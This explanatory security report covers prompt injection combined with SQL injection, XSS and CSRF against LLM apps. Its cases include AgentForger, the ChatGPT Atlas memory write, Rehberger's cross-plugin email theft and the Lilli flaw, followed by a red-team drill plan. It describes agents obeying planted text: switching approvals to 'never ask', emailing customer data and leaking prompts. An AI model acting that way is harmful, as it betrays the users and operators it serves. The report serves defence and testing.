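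Pedro and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero, so the 30 runs of each attack were nearly identical. A success rate of 100% means that a chosen attack worked reliably. It doesn't measure what share of an ordinary attacker's attempts would succeed.

### Older and newer models

Pedro and colleagues then tried the attacks on seven models, including GPT-3.5. The three attacks on the default template worked on all seven. Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to run the agent, and Tulu also ran the chain too poorly to test answer manipulation. On the other five models, both bypasses and the answer manipulation worked with the chain and with the agent.

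The second-query attack had more mixed results. It worked fully on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the email address but then revealed the attack in their answer or got stuck in a loop. The researchers could not reproduce it on GPT-4. One sentence in the paper describes this as a failure of the read bypass, but the results table and the surrounding description both indicate the second-query attack. GPT-4 was also the hardest model to attack overall and needed more complex prompts. The table for the seven models records only whether each attack worked, not how often.

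In August 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reported that similar techniques had failed on newer models, where simple instructions to disregard earlier ones no longer worked reliably. This is reasonable evidence that the 2023 attack wording is out of date, but it is only a short remark in a paper about something else. They do not say how many attempts they made, and they did not try to improve the prompts. Their test application fetched web addresses instead of writing SQL, and they list SQL injection as future work. The remark also does not apply to the first three attacks, which had no rule to override.

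*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tests newer models on databases directly. It examines six data agents, which are systems that answer analytical questions by running database queries and Python code. Four are open-source (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA), and two are commercial services from Databricks and Google's BigQuery.

The researchers defined fourteen attack techniques and generated 25 test inputs for each, using the real table and column names of the databases under test. They finalized all 350 inputs before running any. BigQuery's agent could only run SQL, so it received 275 inputs. Three further runs to compare models brought the total to 3,075 tests.

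The techniques had three kinds of goal, each with its own definition of success:

- **Hijack:** the agent does something unauthorised, however limited the effect.
- **Mislead:** the agent gives a wrong figure within 10% of the one the attacker wanted.
- **Drain:** the agent uses more than five times the normal amount of text or time.

The technique closest to the work of Pedro and colleagues plants SQL in a table cell or column comment, where the agent may copy it into its next query. It was the least effective hijacking technique overall, succeeding in 0% to 48% of tests on the open-source systems, 24% on BigQuery and none on Databricks. Planted Python or shell code succeeded more often, in 16% to 68% of tests on the open-source systems.

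Wang and colleagues changed only the model inside DB-GPT. Planted SQL succeeded in 24% of tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48% with GPT-5.2. Twenty-five inputs per model are too few to rank the models. But GPT-5.2 had resisted every attack in Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's trials, so a model that resists attacks in one application may not resist them in another. Neither study covers models released since the summer of 2026.

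Every technique worked on at least one system, and every system had at least five of the eight weaknesses identified. DataInterpreter had the lowest success rates, but mostly because it often failed to connect to the database, so the attacks never reached it. In a drill that counted only successes, this fault would have looked like a defence.

### Permissions and query checks

Pedro and colleagues tested four defences on a more realistic application, an open-source online bookshop to which they added a chatbot. They filled it with about 212,000 books and two million reviews. They moved the planted text to a product review, and all their attacks worked on the unprotected version.

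| Defence | How it works | Attacks it stopped | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted database role | The chatbot's account can only read | Drop a table, change a record, bypass a ban on writing, trigger a second query | Negligible |
| Query rewriting | Code limits sensitive tables to rows the user may see | Dump a table, bypass a ban on reading | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Preloading | The application puts the user's own data in the prompt beforehand | Dump a table, bypass a ban on reading | 0.7 milliseconds |
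| LLM guard | A second model checks the returned rows for planted instructions | Manipulate an answer, trigger a second query | About 0.4 seconds |

Together, the four defences stopped all seven attacks. However, the paper reports these results as ticks in a table, without success rates, and describes no attempt to design new attacks against the defences.

The restricted role and query rewriting are the strongest of the four because they work no matter what the model writes, and they are also cheap. Preloading lengthens the prompt, which costs money, and the model may still query the table, so preloading works best when the chatbot's account can't read that table.

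The guard is slower, adding 8% to 20% to the time a question took. It is also a language model reading hostile text, so an attacker can try to fool it too, and Pedro and colleagues call it only a partial mitigation. But it was the only defence that stopped answer manipulation, in which the query was an ordinary, permitted read and the harm came from the text it returned.

Later advice is much the same. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only account, a list of permitted tables, and code that parses each generated query and rejects destructive commands. Some guardrail products now include this kind of query check. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey from November, recommends read-only execution and validating each generated query, and warns about instructions hidden in database records.

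Telling the model which data each user may access would be simpler. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested how well this works without an attacker. They gave each model an ordinary question, the user's role and a list of the data that role could access. The model had to write a permitted query or refuse. They counted a violation when the model used forbidden data or answered a question it should have refused.

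GPT-5 committed violations in 2.6% of cases on the easiest of three sets of questions and 17.8% on the hardest. The figures were 4.9% and 13.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 49% and 82% for a small open model specialised in SQL. Newer models may do better, but even 2.6% is too high for a rule that protects personal data, especially as these users were not trying to break it.

Hiding the forbidden tables and columns from the model did not reliably help. With GPT-5 mini, it raised the violation rate on one set of questions from 12.7% to 26.8%. Most of the extra violations were wrong answers rather than leaks, because the model answered using the columns it was given. The model also correctly guessed the names of more hidden columns. Fei and Yang conclude that the database should still enforce the rules. Giving the model the rules is also useful, because users then waste less time on queries that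 the database will reject.

### The same request under two accounts

Suppose customer number 5 logs in to the bookshop and asks the chatbot for every customer's email address. Assume that the model does as she asks and writes this query:

`SELECT email FROM customers`

In the first version of the shop, the chatbot uses a database account with full rights. The database returns every address, the application adds them all to the prompt, and the model lists them in its reply. Even if the model leaves them out, the addresses are already in the prompt and perhaps in the application's logs, and a later message in the same conversation might extract them.

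In the second version, the chatbot has its own account, which can read the few tables it needs and change nothing. Before running a query, the application also replaces the customer table with a smaller one that contains only the current customer's row:

`SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 5) AS own_rows`

The database runs the inner part first, so the model's query runs on a single row and returns the customer's own address. The number 5 comes from her login session, so telling the chatbot that she is customer 6 has no effect on the query. If she asks the chatbot to change someone's address, the model may write the command, but the database will reject it because the database account is read-only.

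Pedro and colleagues tested this rewriting method. Its weak point is the rewriting code, which must find every mention of a sensitive table, even in a long and complicated query. They describe database permissions as applying only to whole tables, but PostgreSQL, the database they used, can also enforce rules on individual rows. This is safer than rewriting because the database applies the rule to every query. The application must then pass the customer's number to the database so that a generated query cannot change it.

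In a drill, testers should check the query and the number of rows it returned, as well as the chatbot's reply. The first version of the shop fails even if the model refuses to list the addresses. Testers can also bypass the model and send a fixed, harmless but unauthorised query through the chatbot's connection. If the query returns other people's rows, the account has too many rights, regardless of how the current model responds.

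A flaw that Datadog found in 2025 in a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server shows that the location of the read-only limit also matters. MCP is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a model tools, such as "run this query", and carries out the calls.

According to Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), Anthropic's example server for PostgreSQL was meant to provide read-only access. It opened a read-only transaction, ran the model's query inside it and then rolled it back. But the server accepted several commands in one query, so a query could close the transaction itself and then change or delete data. A user of a connected chatbot could have exploited this flaw in the server's code with a chat message and deleted the whole database.

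Datadog recommends a restricted account in any case, and such an account would have blocked the deletion. But the server reused its connections, so one user's query could still have changed a setting, such as the query time limit, and made other users' queries fail.

The patch relies on prepared statements, which can contain only one command, and discards each connection after use. Prepared statements are the mechanism behind parameterised queries, but the patch doesn't pass any values separately. Anthropic fixed its source code in May 2025 and archived the project, but the unpatched package still had about 21,000 downloads a week that August.

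### Harm from permitted queries

Even a well-restricted account allows some harmful queries. Wang and colleagues give the example of an analyst who is allowed to see total tax revenue by region but not individual tax records. The analyst requests the total for all regions, then the total without the North, where only one taxpayer lives. Both queries are allowed, but the difference between the two answers is that person's tax.

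Researchers have known about this problem in databases for decades. A data agent makes it easier to exploit because it can plan the series of queries itself when given a general goal. In the tests, attacks on the open-source systems succeeded in 8% to 44% of cases when attackers chose the queries, and in 20% to 40% when the agent planned them. Attacks on BigQuery's agent succeeded in 12% of cases with either method. Databricks resisted attacks when attackers chose the queries, but attacks succeeded in 4% of cases when the agent planned them.

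Limiting each user to their own rows prevents this, since a customer's totals then cover only that customer. But analysts need totals that include other people. For them, the database could refuse to report on very small groups, limit the number of queries or add a little random noise to the answers. Wang and colleagues argue that a system should also keep track of everything it has revealed during a session, because checking each query separately can't detect the problem.

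A permitted query can also be very slow. In one test, LAMBDA combined every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another table the same size. It had no way to cancel the query and stopped responding for 30 minutes. A read-only account doesn't prevent this, because the query only reads data. The database needs its own limits on query time and resource use.

Attacks succeeded most often when they planted information that contradicted the real data. For example, an attacker might upload a document with a false rule for calculating revenue when a note in the database gives the correct one. The agents often relied on the document. These attacks succeeded in 80% of tests on Databricks, 84% on BigQuery and all 25 on DeepAnalyze. Databricks had blocked nearly all the hijacking attempts, often citing its policies, but no policy applied to these attacks. Wang and colleagues recommend that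 developers tell the agent explicitly which sources take priority.

### SQL flaws that plant text

An attack can also start with a SQL flaw, just as it can start with a forged request that plants a false memory. The attacker uses the flaw to write text into a database, and the model reads that text later.

Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* demonstrated this in 2025 with another of Anthropic's example MCP servers, this one for SQLite. The server pasted outside text straight into its SQL commands. In the demonstration, a company stores customers' support tickets through this server, and an AI agent helps staff process them. An attacker fills in the web form with text that makes the server create a second ticket containing instructions for the agent. The agent reads the ticket, follows the instructions and emails a file of customer data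 to the attacker.

A customer could put instructions in an ordinary ticket even without the SQL flaw. The flaw let the attacker set fields that the form did not offer, in this case the ticket's status. The imagined company checked pending tickets for prompt injection but trusted any ticket already marked as open, so the attacker's ticket skipped the check.

Parameterised queries would have closed this entry point completely, because here the developer wrote the command and the customer supplied only values. The agent would still have relied too heavily on data from its own database, so Trend Micro also recommends restricting the agent's access to tools such as email.

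This was a demonstration, not an attack on a real company. Anthropic replied that the server was an archived example and the flaw was out of scope, and it planned no patch. Anthropic had always labelled the code unsuitable for production, but developers had copied it more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it, and some probably used it in production anyway.

Similar flaws have continued to appear in software that connects models to databases:

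- Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting sqlite-mcp package* (2026) describes one in a different SQLite server, which became public in April 2026.
- Akamai reports that the company StarTree added a login option to its server, which makes a SQL injection flaw less serious but leaves it in the code.
- Drupal's *amazee.ai Private AI Provider* (2026), a critical advisory from September, concerns a database that supplies text for AI search. The module did not properly clean the values in search filters before building queries with them.

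These are old mistakes with well-known fixes. An attacker could use one of them to plant text only if the account behind it can write to something the model reads.

The most prominent real case involved Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI assistant. In March 2026, the security company CodeWall published *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, which describes how its automated testing agent found 22 entry points to Lilli's systems that required no login. One of them saved users' searches to a database. The developers had parameterised the values but pasted the field names, which can't be parameterised, directly into the SQL command. Within two hours, the agent could read and write to the whole production database.

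That database also held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that determine how the assistant behaves. An attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, for example to remove safety rules or distort the advice given to consultants. CodeWall does not report changing any prompts. A database can record such changes if its administrators set it up to do so, so CodeWall's claim that they would leave no trace in the logs is too strong.

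McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the flaw and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data. This doesn't necessarily contradict CodeWall, which counted 46.5 million accessible chat messages but says it accessed only what it needed to prove the flaw. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it had a reason to make the discovery sound dramatic, but McKinsey has confirmed that the flaw existed.

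One security director quoted by The Stack said that this wasn't really an AI vulnerability, since the causes were missing logins and an ordinary SQL injection. He was more worried that an attacker could have changed the system prompts. McKinsey closed the unprotected entry points the day after CodeWall's report. Saving searches through a separate database account that couldn't change the system prompts would have protected those prompts even while the SQL flaw remained.

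## Cross-site request forgery and actions taken by agents

An attacker who wants to change the delivery address on a bookshop customer's account can lure the customer to a hostile page that makes her browser submit the shop's address form. The attacker can also put instructions in a book review. When the customer asks the shop's assistant about the book, the model reads the review and calls a tool that changes the address.

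Only the first attack is CSRF in the strict sense, because her browser sends a forged request and the model plays no part. In the second, the application is a confused deputy that sends a genuine tool call under its own permissions. McHugh and colleagues still call such attacks "CSRF-amplified". Singh and colleagues more cautiously use "CSRF-style" for a hypothetical assistant that changes a user's email address or requests a refund because of hidden text on a page. The distinction matters because the two attacks need different defences.

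There is less public evidence on these attacks than on XSS or SQL injection. It consists mainly of a constructed scenario, a company's report that leaves out the technical details, a well-documented flaw that OpenAI has fixed, and a demonstration from 2023. No published study seems to have measured how often forged requests against assistants succeed.

### Forged writes to an assistant's memory

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a two-stage memory attack. A hostile page first forges a request that saves the attacker's text, which takes effect only when the application retrieves it in a later session. In their example, the text is a note that falsely identifies the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet as an institution's verified payment wallet.

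When the user later asks for payment instructions, the model may give the attacker's wallet address. By then the user has probably forgotten the hostile page, and nothing in the new conversation looks suspicious. A red-team test therefore also has to cover later sessions.

Besides memories, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian mention saved preferences, an agent's configuration and its rules for using tools as possible targets. A forged change to those rules could be worse than a false fact, because it might affect what the agent is allowed to do.

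They present all this as a constructed scenario and did not test it. However, forged requests that change stored settings are an old and well-understood flaw, and there is separate evidence that planted memories affect later answers. In 2024, Rehberger altered ChatGPT's long-term memory to record him as a 102-year-old flat-earther from the Matrix, and its later answers reflected this. According to PC Perspective's *OpenAI’s Long Term Memory Can Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2024), OpenAI first said this wasn't really a security concern. It began working on a fix after he built a proof of concept.

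An attacker can also plant a memory without forging a request. Tenable's security advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how text in a website's comment section could make ChatGPT save instructions as memories, and those instructions could then leak the user's other memories. ChatGPT passes web browsing to a second model that has no access to memories, but this separation did not prevent the attack. The advisory lists the flaw as unpatched. A memory planted this way could do as much harm as a forged one, but checking incoming web requests would not catch it, because ChatGPT itself saves the memory.

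### The ChatGPT Atlas report

In October 2025, the browser security company LayerX reported a cross-site request forgery attack on ChatGPT's memory, focusing on OpenAI's new browser, ChatGPT Atlas. In the attack LayerX describes, a logged-in user clicks a link to a hostile page, which makes the browser send a forged request that adds hidden instructions to ChatGPT's memory. Those instructions take effect the next time the user asks ChatGPT for something. Because the memory belongs to the user's account, the attack also affects their other browsers and devices.

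LayerX says that the flaw affects ChatGPT users on any browser, which suggests that it lies in ChatGPT's web service and not in Atlas. It says Atlas users are at greater risk because they are logged in to ChatGPT by default and because Atlas is poor at blocking malicious pages. In LayerX's test, Atlas stopped 6 of 103 real attacks (5.8%), while Chrome stopped 47% and Edge 53%.

LayerX concludes that Atlas users are up to 90% more vulnerable to phishing. This figure seems to come from the share of attacks blocked, since Atlas's 5.8% is about 89% lower than Edge's 53%. Atlas let through about twice as many attacks as Edge. This was a separate test of phishing protection, so it is not evidence that the forged request works.

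LayerX reasonably withheld the details that would let attackers copy the exploit, so outsiders can't check the most important step. LayerX does not identify the request or say which protection was missing. It also says that the user's browser holds a login "cookie or token" without specifying which one the attack used. A hostile page can normally forge only a request that relies on the cookie, because a browser attaches cookies automatically but doesn't attach a token that the site's own scripts have to add to each request.

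LayerX did publish an illustration of the later effect. A user asks ChatGPT to write some code, and the resulting script also downloads code from an attacker's server. ChatGPT included a warning, but LayerX considers it easy to miss. LayerX describes the exploit as running remote code. The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser Exploit Lets Attackers Plant Persistent Hidden Commands* (2025) reports that LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, said it could infect systems with malware. In the illustration, though, the user would still have to run the script.

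LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI, which does not appear to have responded publicly or announced a fix. OpenAI had already commented on Atlas's security in general. Fortune (2025) mentions a logged-out mode, in which ChatGPT acts without the user's account credentials, and a Watch Mode that keeps users aware of what the agent does on sensitive sites. Neither seems designed for this problem, because the agent does not send the forged request. LayerX's claim is plausible, and its report illustrates the consequences but does not publicly demonstrate the forged write.

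### A link that created an agent

The best-documented case is AgentForger, a flaw that Zenity Labs described in July 2026. It affected OpenAI's Workspace Agents, which can use services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive and can run on a schedule. A user creates an agent by describing it to a chat-based builder. Zenity found that a link to the builder could contain a prompt, which the page submitted automatically when it loaded.

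An attacker could therefore send someone a link to the real ChatGPT site that contained the attacker's instructions. The victim had to be logged in, with access to Workspace Agents and at least one service already connected. After one click, the builder did the rest in Zenity's demonstration:

1. It created an agent and attached the services that the victim had connected earlier, so no new consent screen appeared.
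2. It changed the approval setting for Outlook from "Always ask" to "Never ask".
3. It published the agent with several hourly schedules, staggered so that the agent ran every five minutes.
4. It ran the agent immediately in preview mode, which acted on the victim's real accounts.

On each run, the agent checked the victim's inbox for emails from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and emailed back the results. The forged agent kept working after the original session ended, as a planted memory does, but the attacker did not have to wait for the victim to ask a question and could choose new tasks at any time.

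Zenity identifies two causes: the builder acted on text from a link without CSRF protection, and it let that text change security settings. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (April 2026) lists asking for approval among the agents' features, but approval gives little protection against an attacker whose instructions can turn it off.

Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reports that OpenAI removed the risky part of the link and had detected no abuse. ChatGPT's main chat window had behaved similarly. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes links whose prompts the site submitted without confirmation, and The Hacker News (2025) covered this finding seven months before Zenity's report to OpenAI.

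In ordinary CSRF, the hostile page triggers the harmful request directly, whereas the AgentForger link opened a genuine ChatGPT page that then sent the requests. An anti-CSRF token on those requests would probably not have helped, because the genuine page would have included a valid one. The builder should have asked the victim before acting on the prompt.

### The cross-plugin attack of 2023

The main early example of a confused-deputy attack is Rehberger's May 2023 exploit of ChatGPT plugins, an early way to connect ChatGPT to other services. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called it the first working demonstration he had seen of prompt injection stealing private data through plugins.

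Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes how Rehberger first noticed the problem. He had ChatGPT open a web page, and text on the page made it search for flights through the Expedia plugin. This was fairly harmless, so he looked for a plugin with access to private data and found Zapier, which could read a user's email.

In the demonstration, the victim used a browsing plugin called WebPilot to open a page containing the attacker's instructions. ChatGPT followed them and used Zapier to fetch the latest email. It then summarised the email, put the summary into a web address and used WebPilot to open that address, which sent the summary to the attacker's server.

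Rehberger called this "Cross Plugin Request Forgery" because a browser in a CSRF attack and ChatGPT in this one are both confused deputies. This attack did not need a forged browser request or a login cookie, because the user had already given the Zapier plugin access to the email account and ChatGPT called the plugin in the usual way. The attack worked because neither ChatGPT nor the plugin checked whether the user wanted the email read.

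Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required the user to be authenticated. Rehberger stresses the need for authentication because an attacker could otherwise use injected text to make ChatGPT open the confirmation link itself.

OpenAI later issued guidance that it would reject plugins that acted without user confirmation, but Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that OpenAI did not seem to be enforcing this. Of 445 approved plugins, 51 used OAuth, a standard way for users to give one service access to their account on another. Rehberger tested a few of these and found more with the same weakness.

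Chat with Code was one vulnerable plugin. A Reddit user then reported that ChatGPT had created an issue (a public problem report) on the code-hosting site GitHub, apparently by accident, while the plugin was enabled. The story reached the front page of a popular programmers' forum, and OpenAI removed the plugin a few hours later, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*.

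### What each defence can stop

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend five measures for protecting memory. The first three check where a request came from.

With anti-CSRF tokens, the server accepts a new memory only if the request includes the token from the application's own page, so a forged request from a hostile page fails.

**Origin checks.** Browsers label many requests with the site that triggered them, and a page's scripts can't change this label, so the server can use it to reject requests from sites it doesn't accept. The list of accepted sites should be short, because an XSS flaw on any of them lets an attacker send requests with an accepted label. Anthropic's Chrome extension for Claude had a similar problem with its wildcard list of accepted web addresses. Xcitium's *Critical Zero-Click Prompt-Injection Flaw Discovered in Claude Chrome Extension* explains that an update replaced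 the list with a check for a single source.

A site can use the SameSite cookie setting to control when browsers send its login cookie with requests triggered by other sites. "Strict" withholds the cookie from all such requests. "Lax" withholds it from background requests and submitted forms but sends it when a user follows an ordinary link. Neither setting offers much protection against a link like the one in AgentForger, because once the genuine page has opened, its own requests can include the cookie.

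**User confirmation.** The application asks the user for approval before it acts. This can stop both kinds of attack because it depends on what the user wants, not where the request came from. But the confirmation has to be separate from the chat, and the model must not be able to approve it or switch it off. In a different kind of attack on Claude for Chrome, another browser extension forged a click. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the default approval box still blocked access to the user's email unless the user approved it. Users may approve requests without reading them, so it makes sense to reserve confirmation for important changes.

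**Records of where a memory came from.** The application stores the source of each memory and whether the user approved it. When it retrieves the memory, it can treat unapproved text as untrusted and prevent it from determining where a payment goes. This is the only one of the five that acts in the second stage of a memory attack. But if the server accepts a forged request as genuine, it may record the memory as the user's own. The record should therefore include how the memory arrived, such as through a chat or a web request, and whether the user separately confirmed it.

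The table shows what each measure should do in principle. No published test compares them on these attacks.

| Defence | Forged memory write from another site | Link that submits a prompt (AgentForger) | Injected text that misuses an agent's permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-CSRF token | Stops it | Helps only if the link itself must contain a valid token | Does not stop it |
| Origin check | Stops it | Little help, as the genuine page sends the later requests | Does not stop it |
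| Cookie restriction | Usually stops it | Little help | Does not stop it |
| User confirmation | Stops it if the user refuses | Stops it if the user refuses and the prompt can't turn confirmation off | Stops it if the user refuses and the model can't approve the action |
| Record of a memory's source | Limits the later effect if the record is accurate | Little help | Limits the effect of planted memories, but not of immediate actions |

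### Do CSRF tokens fail against AI-enabled attacks?

McHugh and colleagues claim that CSRF tokens fail, but no test supports the claim, and their discussion of CSRF relies on Rehberger's cross-plugin attack. Rehberger does not mention a token failing in his post, and a token would have been irrelevant because the hostile page did not forge a browser request.

A CSRF token also wouldn't stop a browser agent that follows injected instructions. The agent can open the site's real form, which already contains a valid token, and submit it. The request passes the server's check because it did come from the site's own form, and the token isn't designed to check whether the user wanted the action.

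The cases that do involve forged requests don't show CSRF tokens failing either. In the scenario Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed, the attack works only if the server lacks effective CSRF protection. Zenity says the agent builder had none, and LayerX doesn't say what protection ChatGPT had.

McHugh and colleagues are right that CSRF tokens are not enough for an application with an agent. A development team could protect every form with a token and still have an assistant that follows instructions in a book review. Singh and colleagues recommend giving agents only the permissions they need and requiring human approval for their actions. For the bookshop, this could mean letting the assistant look up an order but not change the delivery address until the customer confirms the new one on a separate page.

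Researchers could test the claim fairly simply by sending the same forged memory write to a test assistant with and without a token check, then trying to plant the same memory through injected text. The token check should block the forged request but not affect the injected text.

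## Planning and running a drill

Even the simple test of forged memory writes described above needs a second website, a later session and permission to attack the assistant. A drill combines many such tests. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides red teaming into planning and preparation, planning and conducting attacks, and reporting with plans for improvement. Preparation matters a great deal for hybrid attacks, because testers who don't know where the model's output goes can't tell whether an attack had any effect.

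### Permission and test accounts

A drill starts with written authorisation that lists the systems, accounts and dates it covers, the actions that testers may not take, and the person who can stop the drill. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) recommends that the drill's rules also cover approved tools, data handling, emergency procedures and ways to undo changes.

One chat message to an LLM application may reach systems that belong to several companies. A bookshop, for example, might run its own database but rent its model from one supplier and send email through another. The bookshop can't authorise an attack on the email provider, so the testers need that provider's permission or a stand-in that records messages without sending them.

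The safest place to test is a copy of the application. OWASP's *AI security testing*, part of the public AI Exchange guide, advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system. If the copy's database account has extra rights, for example, the drill may find a flaw that no customer could exploit. The drill could also miss a flaw in the live site if the copy's settings are stricter.

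The copy should contain no real customer data. The team creates accounts for an attacker, two customers and a member of the support staff, and fills them with invented orders and addresses. Each record contains a unique marker, such as a street name that appears nowhere else. If that street name turns up in the wrong reply or in an outgoing web request, the testers know which record leaked. Positive Security could have completed its payment test on the banking assistant if it had used a copy.

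### Mapping what the model reads and what its output reaches

The testers next list every source of text that can end up in the prompt. For the bookshop, these are chat messages, the search box, book reviews, courier notes, uploaded files and saved memories. They also list every sink the model's output can reach. These are the customer's chat page, the support desk's screen, the database, the code that changes addresses and a tool that fetches web pages.

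Six sources and five sinks make 30 possible pairs. Some won't exist in practice, and the team can't test the rest equally well, so it helps to note who can write to each source and whose permissions each sink uses. Anyone with an account can post a review, for example, but only the courier writes delivery notes.

Documents usually reach the model through a search index. The AI Exchange recommends putting test text in a document and letting the real system process it, instead of pasting the text into the prompt. Testers first check that a search finds the document, then check whether the model acts on the test text. Without the first check, they might conclude that the model resisted text it never received.

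A case that the security vendor Rein Security published in July 2026 suggests why the map should list every entry point separately. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports that a major retailer's assistant filtered its main chat window to keep conversations on shopping. The app's ordinary search field had weaker filtering, and Rein used it as the main injection point. Rein describes five stages:

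1. The assistant's product comparison feature fetched outside content that an attacker could control, which allowed indirect prompt injection.
2. The researchers found that the search field processed queries differently and could bypass the filter.
3. The assistant disclosed parts of its internal prompt and information about its tools.
4. The researchers built an input that, according to Rein, ran code in the agent's backend.
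5. They found keys for Google Maps in the mobile app's decrypted traffic.

The fifth stage doesn't seem to depend on the others, since anyone who can decrypt the traffic from their own copy of the app can read the keys. It looks more like a separate finding from conventional testing.

The claim about the fourth stage is the most serious, but SecurityInfoWatch's account doesn't identify the component that ran the code, what the code could reach or how often the attack worked. Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, and the account includes no response from the retailer. Rein says it reported the flaws on 13 March, a day after finding them, and that the retailer had not fixed them by 16 July.

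Rein also says that it changed no production systems and saw no other user's data. It ran the app on a simulated phone, but the app's requests went to the retailer's backend, so if the fourth stage worked as described, the code ran on a system serving real shoppers. The account describes independent research and mentions no permission from the retailer. In a drill, the testers would have permission and could try the same stage on a copy of the system.

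The project also set out to show that companies can't rely on gateways, which inspect the prompts entering a model and the responses leaving it. Rein argues that gateways don't monitor tool calls or the order of an agent's actions. The argument is reasonable, but the retailer case is a vendor's finding that outsiders can't check.

### Choosing the cases

OWASP's 2025 guide divides the tests into four phases. In the model phase, testers check the model on its own for bias, toxic output and weak resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection. They also check whether it will write attack scripts or system commands.

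The implementation phase covers what developers add around the model, such as the system prompt, filters, document store and tools. Testers try to get past the filters, poison the documents the model retrieves and use tools they should not have access to.

In the system phase, testers examine the rest of the deployed application. They check whether model output can run as code, inject commands into templates or alter file paths, and whether firewalls, usage limits and monitoring work. This phase also covers the application's third-party software.

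The runtime phase deals with people and other agents. Testers look at how the assistant hands work to staff, whether staff trust it too readily, and whether a poisoned answer spreads to other systems. They also check whether the team can trace an action back to the input that caused it.

A hybrid attack can cross all four phases. In the Lenovo case, the model wrote the markup, no filter removed it, the chat page ran it, and it ran again when a support agent opened the saved conversation. A company that gave each phase to a different group could test every part of this attack without ever testing them together. OWASP partly addresses this by asking testers to check whether weaknesses in the model also appear in the full system. However, it describes its guide as "a concise list of techniques rather than fully fleshed-out methodologies", so a team has to write the combined test cases itself.

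Microsoft's red team also tests whole products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), it describes red-teaming as going beyond model safety benchmarks by imitating real attacks on end-to-end systems.

The AI Exchange recommends combining AI red-teaming with conventional application testing, because an MCP server, for example, may have SQL injection or XSS flaws. Rehme, Piontek and Marx, of the security firm SRLabs, argue that the worst flaws in AI assistants often have nothing to do with prompt injection. When they reviewed a large organisation's assistant, they started from the address of a backend service, which they found in a script that the public page loaded. A tester who only typed prompts into the chat window would probably have missed it. The attack on McKinsey's Lilli similarly began with entry points that required no login.

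The next step is to turn the map into a table of cases. Each row contains an entry point, a sink and a harmless result that would prove the attack worked. The three web flaws need slightly different rows:

- **XSS:** The customer's page and the support desk's screen get separate rows, because each has its own code for displaying a reply.
- **SQL injection:** Reading and writing get separate rows, because different database permissions control them.
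- **CSRF:** The attack starts on another website. An instruction in a courier note that misuses the assistant's tools needs its own row, since an anti-CSRF token wouldn't stop it.

This is a possible plan for the bookshop:

| Case | Variant | Entry point | Sink | Harmless proof of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reflected XSS | Chat message | The same customer's chat page | A marker script records that it ran and in which test account |
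| 2 | Stored XSS | Chat message in a saved conversation | Support desk's screen | The marker script records the test agent's account |
| 3 | XSS through another person's text | Book review | A different customer's chat page | The marker script records the second customer's account |
| 4 | SQL, reading | Chat question | Database | The database returns another test customer's invented order |
| 5 | SQL, writing | Book review | Database | A value changes in a dummy table with the same permissions as the real ones |
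| 6 | Misused tool call | Courier note | Code that changes addresses | A test account's address changes without the customer's confirmation |
| 7 | CSRF | Page on a second test website | Code that saves memories | An invented preference appears in the memory store and affects an answer the next day |

The proof should do no more than necessary. Developers can learn as much about the account's permissions from one changed value in a dummy table as from a deleted customer table, and the changed value is much easier to undo.

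Each case also needs a comparison without the attack. For case 6, the tester uses an ordinary courier note and asks the assistant the same question. If the address changes anyway, the planted text wasn't the cause. The AI Exchange advises checking that each defence works in normal use before attacking it. If the shop's confirmation page doesn't appear in normal use, for instance, the attack didn't bypass it.

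This plan omits uploaded files and the tool that fetches web pages, although both are on the map. The AI Exchange recommends setting a minimum level of coverage in advance and reporting whatever the team didn't test, because "coverage gaps are findings". The bookshop's report should therefore list uploads and page fetching as untested, or managers might assume the testers found them safe.

### A case that takes two days

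In case 7, the harm appears only in a later session, so the testers have to plan for a delay:

1. On the first day, a test customer logs in to the shop and then opens a page on the second test website. The page makes the browser send the shop a request to save an invented preference for books about lighthouses.
2. The tester looks in the memory store. If the preference is missing, the server's logs should show whether the shop rejected the request or never received it.
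3. The customer logs out, logs in the next day on another device and asks the assistant to recommend a book.
4. The tester checks whether the application added the preference to the prompt and whether the recommendation reflects it.

A second test customer, who never opened the hostile page, asks the same question. If the assistant recommends lighthouse books to both, the recommendation is not evidence that the forged memory had an effect.

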